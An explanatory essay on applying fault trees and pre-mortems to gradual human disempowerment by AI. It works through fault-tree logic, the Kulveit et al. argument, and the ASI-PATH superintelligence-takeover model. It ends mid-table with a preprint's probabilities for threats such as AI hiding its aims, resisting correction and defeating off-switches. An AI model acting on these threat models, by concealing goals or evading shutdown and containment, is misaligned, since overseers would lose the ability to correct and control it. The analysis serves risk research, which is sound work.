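# Fault trees and pre-mortems for a gradual loss of human influence

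## What is a fault tree, and what is gradual disempowerment?

A fault tree is a diagram that uses logic gates to show which combinations of causes can produce one undesired event. Engineers draw fault trees for missiles, nuclear reactors and aircraft, and the undesired event is usually an accident. Gradual disempowerment is an effectively irreversible loss of human influence over societal systems, such as the economy, culture and the state, that happens in small steps as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation in them. Most people would also consider this an undesired event, but it would not happen at a single moment and might be impossible to date.

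People who want to prevent a gradual loss of human influence need to know which conditions are necessary for it, which causes would produce several of those conditions at once, and where someone could intervene. A fault tree provides this kind of information about a machine. A pre-mortem, an exercise in which people imagine a failure and explain it, does so more loosely. It is an open question how far either method applies to a slow change in a whole society. Much of the answer depends on the rules of fault trees, which are stricter than a drawing of boxes and lines suggests.

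### Origins

Fault trees were first used to study how likely the Minuteman, an American nuclear missile, was to launch without an order. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* credits Bell Telephone Laboratories with introducing them in a launch control study of 15 September 1962, while Ericson (1999) names H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell as the originators and dates the method to 1961. The nuclear power industry was next. According to Wellock, in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the engineer Norman Rasmussen proposed in 1972 to estimate the chance of a major reactor accident by adding up the probabilities of a great many chains of component failures. The result was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which estimated the probability of an accident that had never happened. A history by the Commission acknowledges that the report's summary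 stated very low probabilities with more assurance than the limited data allowed, and the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary after an outside review. But the reviewers also wanted the Commission to use fault trees more widely, and for that purpose Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) turned a staff training course into a textbook, *Fault Tree Handbook*. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), who updated it for NASA in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, describe the 1981 book as the leading source on how to do the analysis.

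### The method on a small example

The analyst puts the undesired event, called the top event, at the head of the tree. Below it, the analyst places the events that could cause it, joined by a gate. An AND gate passes a fault up only if all its inputs occur, while an OR gate does so if at least one occurs. The analyst then breaks down each input in the same way, until every branch ends in a basic event, a cause that the tree does not break down further. Every event in the tree either occurs or does not, a binary view that Stamatelatos and colleagues call intrinsic to the method.

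Vesely and colleagues teach the procedure on a system of five parts. When A receives a signal, it sends one to both B and C. Each of these then signals D, which needs only one of the two signals to pass one on to E. The parts could be circuits or valves, or, they add, part of a corporation's chain of command. In a corporation, A might be a director, B and C two deputies, D a plant manager, and E the crew who carry out the order. The top event is "no signal to E", which here means that the crew receive no order. Vesely and colleagues leave out the wires or messengers between the parts, which amounts to assuming that they never fail.

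Why would E get no signal? Because D puts none out. That can happen in two ways: D receives a signal and fails to pass it on, or D receives no signal. An OR gate joins them. A failure inside D is a basic event, so that branch stops. D receives no signal only if B and C are both silent, which calls for an AND gate. B is silent either because B fails or because nothing reaches B, and the same goes for C. Vesely and colleagues leave the remaining steps to the reader. Nothing reaches B or C if A is silent, and A is silent either because A fails or because A never got a signal in the first place. With the lowest steps run together, the tree looks like this:

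```
No signal to E (no output from D)
└─ OR
   ├─ D fails
   └─ No input to D
      └─ AND
         ├─ No output from B
         │  └─ OR: B fails / A fails / A gets no input
         └─ No output from C
            └─ OR: C fails / A fails / A gets no input
```

The drawing is a little deceptive. "A fails" sits near the bottom, beneath an AND gate, where a reader might take it for a minor cause that needs a partner. Some algebra corrects the impression. Write $d$, $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the failures of D, A, B and C, and $n$ for "A gets no input". A plus sign stands for OR and multiplication for AND, so the top event $T$ is

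$$T = d + (b + a + n)(c + a + n)$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives nine products, most of them redundant. The product $a \cdot a$ is simply $a$, because an event that occurs along with itself has just occurred. The product $a \cdot c$ adds nothing either, since $a$ is already enough without $c$. After these deletions the expression is

$$T = d + a + n + bc$$

Each term is a minimal cut set, a smallest set of basic events that together produce the top event. The tree has four of them: D fails; A fails; A gets no input; B and C both fail. Having two routes, through B and C, protects the system only against a failure in one of them. If A produces no output, neither B nor C has anything to pass on.

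Cut sets also make the arithmetic easy. Suppose each of the three single failures has a probability of 0.001, and B and C are less reliable, each failing with a probability of 0.01. B and C then fail together with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, and the probabilities of the four cut sets add up to 0.0031. The exact figure is about 0.003097, because addition double-counts cases in which two cut sets occur at once. Vesely and colleagues accept that small error as long as the events are independent and their probabilities are below about 0.1.

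B and C are each ten times as likely to fail as any other component, yet their joint failure accounts for only about 3 per cent of the total probability, compared with about 32 per cent for each of the single failures. An engineer with money for one improvement would do better to spend it on a component other than B or C. This assumes that B and C fail independently. In the extreme case where C fails whenever B does, the probability that both fail is 0.01, which is higher than that of all the other failures in the tree combined.

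For prevention, the useful question is the reverse one: what would have to hold for the top event not to occur? Negating the expression for $T$ turns every OR into an AND and every AND into an OR. With a prime for "does not occur",

$$T' = d'\,a'\,n'\,(b' + c') = d'\,a'\,n'\,b' + d'\,a'\,n'\,c'$$

These two terms are the minimal path sets. A minimal path set is a smallest set of basic events whose prevention rules out the top event. The crew are certain to get their order if the director receives it and passes it on, the plant manager passes it on, and one of the two deputies does too. Either deputy is enough, so there are two path sets. Vesely and colleagues remark that analysts often don't work out the path sets. They may be the more valuable half of the analysis when nobody could repair the outcome afterwards, because each one lists what is enough to prevent it.

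However, Vesely and colleagues warn that a fault tree includes only the faults the analyst judges most credible, not every possible cause of its top event. A path set therefore protects completely against the causes in the tree but gives no protection against causes the analyst never thought of.

### Rules for building the tree

By 1981 analysts had been drawing fault trees for well over a decade, and Vesely and colleagues thought those who drew successful ones had all followed the same few rules.

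The analyst should state what each fault is and when it occurs, writing "Motor fails to start when power is applied" rather than "motor trouble". The "when" matters because the same state can be harmless at one moment and a fault at another. In the book's main worked example, a pump fills a pressure tank in 60 seconds. Closed relay contacts are normal during those 60 seconds and become a fault only if they stay closed longer. The book advises analysts not to be afraid of wordy statements, and to draw a bigger box if the words do not fit.

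Under each fault the analyst looks for its immediate, necessary and sufficient causes, one step at a time. Vesely and colleagues also call this the "Think Small" rule. In the signal example, writing "no input to D" directly beneath "no signal to E" would leave out the failure of D itself, which is one of the four cut sets. In the pressure tank example, a pressure switch should stop the pump through a relay when the tank is full. Students who get the tank as an exercise most often jump from the rupture straight to the pressure switch and miss the relay, whose failure alone can burst the tank. By the book's figures, the relay accounts for 86 per cent of the probability of a rupture. A companion rule guards against the same mistake by having the analyst define all the inputs to a gate before developing any one of them.

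The inputs to an OR gate are more specific descriptions of the output, not causes of it, so causality never passes through an OR gate. This is the least intuitive of the rules. In one example, the inputs to the fault "valve is failed closed" are a valve closed through hardware failure, a valve closed through human error and a valve closed for testing. Each of these is a closed valve. Likewise, in the signal example, "no input to D" is shorthand for "no output from D because it has no input". The inputs to an AND gate, by contrast, jointly cause the output. If two diesel generators and a battery all fail, the three failures together cause the plant to lose its onsite direct-current power.

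If an event beneath an OR gate contributes to the output but is not a version of it, another condition is missing, and the event belongs under an AND gate with that condition. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, an introduction to the method for aircraft designers, gives the example of a slippery runway, which can help cause an aircraft to leave the runway in combination with a failed antiskid unit and a severe crosswind. Putting "slippery runway" under an OR gate would mean that an aircraft leaves the runway every time the surface is slippery.

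Finally, under the "No Miracles" rule, if a part would pass a fault along by working normally, the analyst must assume that it works normally and may not count on a lucky second breakdown to stop the sequence.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out the argument that such a loss of influence could happen. The paper appeared in January 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICML later published a version under a title that opens with the word *Position*. Most scenarios of AI catastrophe involve a sudden takeover by AI systems that scheme or coordinate against people. Kulveit and colleagues need neither the suddenness nor the scheming. They apply the word "alignment", which AI researchers normally use of AI systems, to economies and states as well, and mean by it the degree to which a system satisfies what people want. Their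 six claims are these:

1. People take part in large societal systems such as governments and economies, and these systems broadly produce outcomes that people prefer. That alignment is neither automatic nor inherent.
2. Two things maintain it: explicit human action, such as voting and consumer choice, and the systems' implicit reliance on human labour and cognition. The reliance is easy to overlook, because nobody has ever seen it absent.
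3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and cognition, people lose some of their ability to align them by either route, and the outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may follow those incentives more effectively than people do and make the outcomes worse.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can aggravate misalignment in the rest. Economic power can shape regulation, for instance, and the new regulation can then add to economic power.
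6. If the systems become more and more misaligned, especially in a correlated way, people would likely end up disempowered, with no meaningful command of resources or influence over outcomes. Even staying alive might become unfeasible, and the authors count this as an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends mostly on the distinction between explicit and implicit influence. People have explicit influence when they deliberately steer a societal system, by voting, striking, boycotting a company, or refusing to work in an industry they dislike. They have implicit influence when a system needs their labour and thought to function. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate implicit influence with coffee. A shopper can reliably buy a cup because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas keep a long supply chain going, mostly out of self-interest, and because the shopper also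 earns money by doing useful work. Nobody has to direct this economy towards human wants, because people both do the work and buy the products. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), and the share of GDP that pays for labour has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. If AI did the work, by default money would no longer go mainly to workers, and shoppers would have less to spend.

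The two kinds of influence overlap. A strike is deliberate and therefore explicit, but it hurts an employer only because the employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage once AI offers an alternative to human workers. A vote does not depend on the voter's job, but they also argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. If they are right, explicit and implicit influence are poor substitutes for each other, unlike the two deputies in the chain of command.

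The evidence for all this is indirect. A steady labour share shows that economies have needed people, but not what would happen to people an economy did not need. There is no historical test either, because every past society has relied on people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this was true even of governments that seized property, revoked rights or committed genocide, and that this reliance left people some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic human needs. The forecast therefore rests on reasoning about incentives, which may be sound, but the predicted outcome has not been observed anywhere.

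The claims are also written in ordinary prose, with plenty of "may" and "might", and prose can leave unclear how causes combine, which a fault tree must specify. Kulveit and colleagues write, for example, that a declining labour share reduces what households can spend unless there are unprecedented changes in redistribution. In a fault tree, that sentence becomes an AND gate with two inputs, a falling labour share and the absence of such changes, and a government could work on the second.

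The six claims also leave partly open how bad the end state would be. For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder version, relative disempowerment, and a harsher one, absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep considerable wealth, perhaps through capital ownership or a basic income, while AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich, because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials.

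### The pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, people assume that a plan has already failed and write down why. For gradual disempowerment, participants would suppose that some decades from now people no longer have any real say over their economies or governments, and would work backwards to explain how that happened. Like a fault tree, a pre-mortem starts from the undesired outcome, but it has no gates, and participants don't have to show that the causes they name are necessary or sufficient.

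## Can a gradual loss of influence serve as a top event?

Fault tree analysts study failure instead of success partly because people agree more easily on what counts as failure. This counts against using gradual disempowerment as a top event. Vesely and colleagues give the example of a new aircraft meant to fly high, go far without refuelling, move fast and carry a heavy load. The finished aircraft will probably trade some of these qualities for others, and people may disagree about whether it is a success, but they would mostly agree that a crash is a failure.

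They give two more reasons for modelling failure rather than success. Success usually consists of quantities that vary continuously, such as efficiency or output, and these are hard to turn into events that either happen or do not. In practice, there are also more ways to succeed than to fail, so modelling success might take several hundred models to cover its various definitions. The Minuteman analysts covered the whole missile system with only three fault trees, for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental ignition of the motor and a "fault launch".

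Gradual disempowerment is a bad outcome, but it resembles success in all three respects. Influence over an economy or a state comes in degrees. Humans could lose much of their influence over the economy but little over the state, or the reverse, so the outcome has many versions. People would also disagree about which versions are bad.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The disagreement would mostly concern relative disempowerment, the milder version, in which people stay well off. Kulveit and colleagues describe how it could happen in the economy, culture and the state. Human art and scholarship might flourish as never before and still become marginal. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the Indigenous cultures of North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever thanks to modern tools but have little influence in the countries around them. In the case of the state,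 crime might fall, public services might improve and elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass and even what the law is, and protest would become ineffective. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the cultural version is "not obviously bad in and of itself", although it would leave people less able to steer their culture.

Absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, is much more like the aircraft in flames. It too has versions outside the economy. In culture, AI-driven media can reliably override people's judgement, or people can no longer understand or benefit from the culture around them. In politics, the state treats people as a nuisance to be managed, under laws they cannot follow without AI help.

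An analyst could avoid most of the controversy by making absolute disempowerment the top event, but the tree would then not register a failure if people became permanently powerless while remaining comfortable. People might lose their influence long before they went hungry, or without ever going hungry. Kulveit and colleagues would count the economic version of relative disempowerment as an enormous loss even if living standards never fell below today's.

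### Choosing the size and the date

Vesely and colleagues warn that a top event can be too general, which makes the analysis unmanageable, or too specific, which makes the analysis too narrow. They also think it is futile to analyse something nobody can clearly identify. They remark that an analyst can identify the plumbing of a house but not Dante's Inferno, even though Dante divided it neatly into levels.

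*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines "loss of human agency and autonomy" in terms that would be too general for a fault tree. The category covers people who delegate key decisions to AI and may then feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life, or become mentally enfeebled. Each of these outcomes would need its own tree, and the definition does not specify how severe any of them must be to count. By contrast, "Labour's share of income in the United States falls below 30 per cent" is too narrow. A tree for that event would cover wages and automation, but it would miss a country in which everyone has a job and nobody's vote makes any difference.

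Even an event of the right size needs a date, because every event in a fault tree either has occurred or has not. Suppose that labour's share of national income starts at 60 per cent, roughly the long-standing American figure, and falls by one percentage point a year. The year in which workers lose their influence over the economy then depends on the threshold an analyst chooses. A threshold of 50 per cent gives year 10, 30 per cent gives year 30, and 10 per cent gives year 50.

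These analysts agree on the figure for every year, but the first two will put the probability that the event occurs within 40 years at 1, and the third will put it at 0. More data would not help, because they already have all of it. There is also no obviously better place for the line. Wherever an analyst puts it, the year before the event and the year of the event differ by one percentage point, and it is hard to believe that one point separates having influence from having lost it. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap. If someone removes grains from a heap one at a time, no single removal seems to stop it from being a heap.

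A continuous quantity does not rule out a fault tree, though. Vesely and colleagues use the example of a Mr X, who drives to his office and wants to arrive at 8.30. Arriving by 9.00 still counts as a marginal success. Lateness is as continuous as labour's share of income, but Mr X's journey has a purpose, so the analyst knows roughly where to draw the lines. Vesely and colleagues suggest a similar scale for a company that builds an airliner, on which the worst tolerable failure is the point where the company only just survives. Beyond that point the consequences change in kind. A similar point would help to define disempowerment, but Kulveit and colleagues list the search for "key thresholds or tipping points" among the questions that researchers have yet to answer.

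### A slow decline with a sudden end

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a gradual process that does reach a definite point. The paper quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who holds that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history", which would suit a fault tree very well. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis adds a second kind of catastrophe, in which many smaller disruptions caused by AI gradually weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which society cannot recover.

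Kasirzadeh's example is a "perfect storm" set in 2040. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fabricated content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has made people careful about what they say. Hackers exploit internet-connected mirrors and refrigerators in people's homes. None of this threatens humanity's existence by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, riots follow, and distrust from years of disinformation makes it harder to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

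The attack used as the trigger has a date, but it is the date of a collapse, and gradual disempowerment does not require one. A rich society whose people decide nothing could keep functioning indefinitely, and in that case the trigger would not supply the missing year.

The trigger also moves the vagueness one level down the tree. Kasirzadeh's collapse requires both a shock and a society too fragile to withstand it, so an AND gate joins the two conditions. The shock is a clear event, but "too fragile" is a matter of degree, just as "too little influence" was, and Kasirzadeh leaves evaluating the critical thresholds to other work.

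It is also uncertain whether the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. That is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but less reason to think that nobody could rebuild afterwards.

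### Three definitions

If no trigger supplies the date, the definition has to. There are at least three ways to write one.

**A threshold on measured quantities.** The analyst chooses one or more quantities, a minimum level for each, and a period, such as ten years. The top event occurs when all the quantities have stayed below their minimum levels for the whole period.

The top event can be defined as a point of no return, the earliest moment from which people's influence will end up below a stated level and stay there, whatever they do. This could happen while people still have jobs and votes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses a stricter version for what it calls permanent human disempowerment, which requires that people have already lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. Temporary delegation or dependence does not qualify.

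The top event can be defined as a **failure on demand**, which occurs when people try to reverse a major decision through every available channel and cannot. Two of the six top events that Vesely and colleagues offer as suitable examples have this form: a reactor's spray system gives no spray when demanded, and a car does not start when the driver turns the key. This definition gives a slow decline a specific date. A spray pump might rust for years, but the top event occurs when the operators call for water and get none.

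The third definition still doesn't specify who "people" are or what counts as a fair attempt. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Each part of that definition rules out a bad test. A demand for the impossible would fail in any society, a demand that the authorities were about to grant anyway would succeed even if people had no influence, and a single success might be luck.

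Chin and colleagues add that control is relative to who has it and at what level. A town might fail to stop a decision that the whole country could stop. One expert in the survey worries about people delegating their decisions to two AI companies' tools, which would increase the owners' influence. This would not count as a loss of control under a definition that only requires some humans to be in charge, because the owners are human too.

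A fuller version might therefore read: "For ten years, a majority of a country's adults try to remove AI systems from a major public function, such as policing, by voting, litigation, strikes, boycotts and refusal to cooperate, and the systems remain in place." Ten years is arbitrary, as any period would be, but the period only determines how long to wait before answering yes or no to whether the event has occurred.

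### Three test cases

A good definition should give sensible results for cases on which people can more or less agree. A rich society whose people decide nothing should count as disempowered, however comfortable it is. A long dictatorship that eventually ends should not, because gradual disempowerment is effectively irreversible. Delegation that people freely chose and still endorse should not count either, at least while they could take it back. The definitions give these results:

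| Definition | Rich society whose people decide nothing | Long dictatorship that ends | Delegation freely chosen and still endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Depends on the quantity | Event, if the quantity is political | Event, if the quantity is AI's share of decisions |
| Point of no return | Event, if there is no way back | No event | No event, unless there is no way back |
| Failure on demand | Event, but only if people try | Depends on which channels count | No event |

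In the rich society, a threshold on household income would miss the problem, since people might live well on a basic income. A threshold on labour's share would detect it, but would also be crossed in a society whose people live off their investments and still govern themselves. The share of important decisions that people make would be a better measure. Failure on demand has a different problem, because contented people may never demand anything. A car may have a dead battery for months, but it never fails to start if nobody turns the key. The analyst can cover this case by changing the wording to "would fail if people tried", but must then work out how an attempt would go without seeing one.

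If the threshold is whether votes affect policy, a dictatorship that falls after forty years wrongly counts as the top event, and a longer qualifying period only excludes the shorter dictatorships. Defining the event as the point of no return gives the right answer, but only in hindsight. Someone living in the thirtieth year of the regime cannot know that it will fall in the fortieth. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that the loss is permanent. Even many failed revolts would not prove it, because a later revolt could succeed and show that the society had not passed the point of no return.

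Under the third definition, a crushed uprising counts as a failure on demand only if people had tried "every available channel". Kulveit and colleagues observe that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that the threat of a coup or uprising restrains the worst abuses. If soldiers and officials could still refuse to serve, the protesters have not used every channel, and the regime does not meet the definition. AI-run police and armies would close that channel. On this strict reading, the definition separates past dictatorships from the situation Kulveit and colleagues fear. But people rarely try everything at once, so a society might meet the definition for a long time before anyone could confirm it.

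The most difficult case is delegation that people have chosen. A threshold on AI's share of decisions counts it as disempowerment, because the share is the same whether AI systems are helping people or displacing them. Kulveit and colleagues also list that distinction as an open research question. If the top event is defined as the point of no return, the test is whether people could reverse the arrangement. If they could not, the event has occurred even though they approve of the arrangement. One reason to disregard their approval is that their children would inherit the arrangement without having chosen it.

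Failure on demand gives the right answer here, because nobody has asked for anything back and so nothing has failed. But the contented people in the rich society have not asked for anything back either. The two societies differ only in what would happen if people changed their minds, and they could look identical from the outside. Kulveit and colleagues stress that culture forms people's preferences as well as reflecting them, so people might also endorse the arrangement because AI systems have shaped their views. In that case they would have lost both the wish to make a demand and the ability to win one, and even the conditional wording would detect only the loss of ability.

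Failure on demand is still the best of the three as the top event of a fault tree. It specifies what goes wrong and when, and it has a yes-or-no answer. It needs the conditional wording, because otherwise it would miss societies that are content and never make the demand. The point of no return better describes what would make the outcome a catastrophe, but nobody could establish that it had happened. An analyst can treat permanence as a separate question about how serious a given failure is, and reserve thresholds for early warnings.

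### What researchers have started to measure

Most of the indicators that researchers published or proposed in 2025 and 2026 would work with a threshold. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision. For culture they propose the proportion of widely consumed content that people create, and for politics the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. They don't give a critical level for any of these. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that methods similar to time-series forecasting might detect disempowerment before its worse effects arrive. It also argues that, even within military AI, researchers first need a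 formal framework that clearly defines what they want to detect.

Other work measures individuals or the products they use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in people's actual use of AI assistants, and distinguishes this "situational" kind from the more permanent and structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests how far AI assistants support a person's capacity to shape their own future, and acknowledges that any such test involves value judgements. An analyst could set thresholds on either measure, but neither would measure a society as a whole, since a country of independent-minded users might still have a government that ignores them.

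*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) comes closer to a failure on demand, though only for one person in a mathematical model. The person takes advice from an AI system, and the index of disempowerment at time $t$ is

$$\mathrm{Dis}_t = V^{\text{alone}} - \mathbb{E}[V_t]$$

Here $V^{\text{alone}}$ is what the person could have attained at the start with no adviser, and $\mathbb{E}[V_t]$ is what they can now expect to attain, judged by their original goals. If someone could have reached 10 alone and can now expect 7, the index is 3. Good advice that raised the expectation to 12 would make the index −2, so beneficial delegation does not count as a loss. The model also includes a fallback, which is what the person could still secure if they disregarded the advice. This fallback can shrink while their goals stay the same, leaving them with less if they try to take back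 control. The model leaves out cases where the adviser changes the person's goals, which are the hardest part of chosen delegation to judge.

For whole societies, the proposal that best fits a failure on demand is one of Kulveit and colleagues' political indicators, how effectively traditional democratic mechanisms influence outcomes. They do not explain how to measure it. One way would be to record each serious attempt, by vote, lawsuit or strike, to reverse a decision that AI systems make or carry out, and to note whether it succeeded and how long it took. A falling success rate would give people some warning while a few attempts still worked.

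## What happened when fault trees were used for social failures and AI catastrophe?

Educational planners took up fault trees in the 1970s, just over ten years after engineers first used them on the Minuteman missile. In *Fault Tree Analysis: A Research Tool for Educational Planning*, the Alameda County School Department in California assessed whether the method suited education. *A Fault Tree Approach to Analysis of Behavioral Systems* (Stephens, 1974) presented a version from Brigham Young University, and *Fault Tree Analysis: An Emerging Methodology for Instructional Science* (Wood and colleagues, 1979) set out the steps for people who study teaching.

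The planners wanted fault trees for much the same reason as the engineers did. *Fault Tree Analysis* (Barker and Petersen, 1984), a conference paper for people who design training, explains Stephens's approach and recommends fault trees for organisations that cannot easily agree on what counts as success.

### Fault trees for schools

The analyst first lists what the organisation is trying to achieve, the functions this requires, and the tasks within each function. The top event is the failure of the whole mission, or of one function or task. Each box below it has the form "failure of ... because of ...". Someone planning a district's reading programme might write "failure of the programme because of failures in teacher training", and beneath that "failure of teacher training because schools did not release teachers from class". A branch ends when the analyst reaches something the organisation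 could fix.

People who know the organisation then use their judgement to rank the events on each level. The highest-ranked events form a "strategic path" down the tree, which managers use to decide where to move money, add a backup or watch more closely. Stephens also wrote a computer program that calculates relative probabilities, but Barker and Petersen think inspection is often enough for a small tree (fewer than 300 events).

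Barker and Petersen report that AND gates are much rarer in fault trees for behavioural systems than in those for hardware, and in most cases do not appear at all. A planner can therefore learn little from the tree's logic. If every gate is an OR gate, each basic event is a minimal cut set by itself, and the only minimal path set contains every basic event. A planner with 200 basic events learns that any one of them would cause failure and that preventing failure means preventing all 200. The structure gives no reason to start with one rather than another, so the priorities come entirely from the ranking.

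It is also doubtful that behavioural systems work this way. A reading programme can usually succeed even if its textbooks arrive late. Putting "textbooks arrive late" under an OR gate implies that the programme fails every time this happens, which is the same mistake as putting a slippery runway under an OR gate. Barker and Petersen make this mistake in their own illustration. The top event, A, occurs if either B or C occurs, and C occurs if either F or G does. But they expect F to happen in normal operation, and it may not cause a failure by itself. Read literally, the drawing implies that the system fails in normal operation. F should have been joined to another event by an AND gate. Behavioural trees may therefore have few AND gates partly because analysts habitually treated contributing causes as sufficient ones.

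By 1984 the method still had what Barker and Petersen call "great; but relatively untested potential". They describe no case in which anyone compared a programme's later failures with its fault tree. The trees may well have helped people talk about their organisation, which Barker and Petersen count as one of the main benefits, but a pre-mortem could do that too.

### From nuclear war to superintelligence

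Nuclear war is a social failure that works much better as the top event of a fault tree than a disappointing school programme does, because it either happens or it doesn't. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) cites nuclear war as a precedent for its use of fault trees. Barrett and Baum had published an analysis of inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia with Hostetler in 2013.

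Their 2016 model, ASI-PATH, applies the method to artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. It follows a scenario that worried researchers at the time. People build a "seed AI" that can improve itself or design better successors, the improvements build on one another, and the resulting superintelligence gains a big enough lead to take over the world, called a decisive strategic advantage. In the top event, the superintelligence uses this advantage to cause a major global catastrophe, such as human extinction.

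Six conditions must all hold for this to happen:

1. A self-improving AI is able to reach superintelligence.
2. People build a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, so that the superintelligence gains its advantage.
4. People try and fail to make its goals safe, or do not try.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the superintelligence from acting unsafely.

Unlike the educational trees, this one has a useful structure near the top, where an AND gate joins six conditions, so removing any one of them prevents the catastrophe. In practice there are fewer than six opportunities, because nobody can change whether the first condition is true. Barrett and Baum also report the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that nobody could deter an AI that already had a decisive strategic advantage. If he is right, the sixth condition holds whenever the others do, so it offers no separate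 way to prevent the catastrophe.

Lower down, the model uses catch-all branches for whatever the analyst has not listed. It has boxes for "other seed AI", other novel designs, other attempts at making goals safe and other ways in which such an attempt might fail. These boxes keep the tree formally complete, but they are less useful for prevention, because nobody can design a safeguard against an unspecified cause and people tend to underestimate how much such a box contains. Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities anywhere in the model, because they consider many of the values highly uncertain.

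Barrett and Baum were also unsure of some of the model's logic. One part covers four safety measures that developers might build into a seed AI before it starts to improve itself: safe goals, stable goals, openness to further training, and other measures. Any one of these might be enough. For instance, an AI that stays open to training might not need safe goals at the start, because people could correct them later. In that case, the safeguards fail only if all four measures fail, which calls for an AND gate. But all four might be necessary, since safe goals are of little use if they change during self-improvement. The safeguards would then fail if any one measure failed, which calls for an OR gate. Barrett and Baum label the gate "AND/OR?" and use the same label for the gate above it, which joins measures taken before the AI's rapid improvement to measures taken during it.

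Not knowing which gate applies can matter far more than not knowing a probability. Suppose that each of the four measures fails with a probability of 0.1, independently of the others. With an AND gate, the probability that the safeguards fail is 0.0001. With an OR gate, it is about 0.34, more than 3,000 times as high. Barrett and Baum suggest that an analyst could assign a probability to each gate and average the results. If the two gates are equally likely, the average is about 0.17, which is far from the result under either one. Reporting both results and trying to find out which gate is right would be more informative.

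Choosing a gate is difficult even where Barrett and Baum don't express doubt. They write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail "or" if people fail to contain the finished superintelligence. Their next sentence restates this as a case in which the AI becomes superintelligent "and" nobody contains it. The second version must be correct, because if the AI never becomes superintelligent, there is no superintelligence to contain. With an OR gate, the failure of either protection would be enough for containment to fail, when in fact both have to fail.

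### Losing control without a catastrophe

ASI-PATH barely covers gradual disempowerment, partly by design. Barrett and Baum avoid defining a major global catastrophe, except to assume that "it is not inherently catastrophic for humanity to lose control of its own destiny". So a superintelligence could hold complete power over people indefinitely without triggering the top event, as long as it did nothing terrible with that power. They call the assumption contestable and say they are not advocating it. They adopted it because much of the discussion of superintelligence effectively did so already, and because it seemed a reasonable place to start.

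Under Barrett and Baum's assumption, a comfortable society whose people decide nothing would not be a failure, but Kulveit and colleagues would consider it an enormous loss. Absolute disempowerment might be bad enough to count as a failure, but in the tree it can happen only if a single self-improving AI or its successors gain a decisive advantage.

The interventions in the model have the same focus. They include boards that review risky research, more research on AI safety, built-in limits on what an AI can do, AI systems that police other AI systems, and technology that enhances human abilities. Most of these could work perfectly and labour's share of income could still fall to zero. Enhancing human abilities might be an exception, because enhanced workers could stay useful for longer, but Barrett and Baum include it to help people keep up with a slowly improving AI.

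### Putting a number on loss of control

Barrett and Baum hoped that someone would replace their yes-or-no variables with numbers. A preprint posted in June 2026, without peer review, attempted this for a different tree and estimated a 12.8 per cent chance that people will lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It uses a bow-tie diagram, in which a fault tree on the left leads from threats to the top event in the middle, and an event tree on the right leads from there to possible consequences. Barriers on the left are meant to stop the threats, and those on the right to limit the damage.

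The preprint gives each of six threats a starting probability, and each barrier a probability of failure on demand. Multiplying along a row gives the probability that the threat occurs and gets past all its barriers:

| Threat | Starting probability | Barriers, with probability of failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI repeatedly improves itself | 0.15 | Containment (0.60); limits on computing power and model size (0.40); scalable alignment techniques (0.45) | 0.016 |
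| AI seeks power and resources | 0.18 | Safety tests and audits (0.50); international governance (0.55); limits on computing power and model size (0.40) | 0.020 |
| AI hides its real aims | 0.20 | Training to accept correction (0.60); interpretability and monitoring (0.50); scalable alignment techniques (0.45) | 0.027 |
| AI's values become impossible to correct | 0.12 | Oversight protocols (0.55); interpretability and monitoring (0.50); scalable alignment techniques (0.45) | 0.015 |
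| AI defeats its off-switches | 0.14 | Hardware failsafe (0.65); redundant kill switches (0.60); limits on computing power and model size (0.40) | 0.022 |
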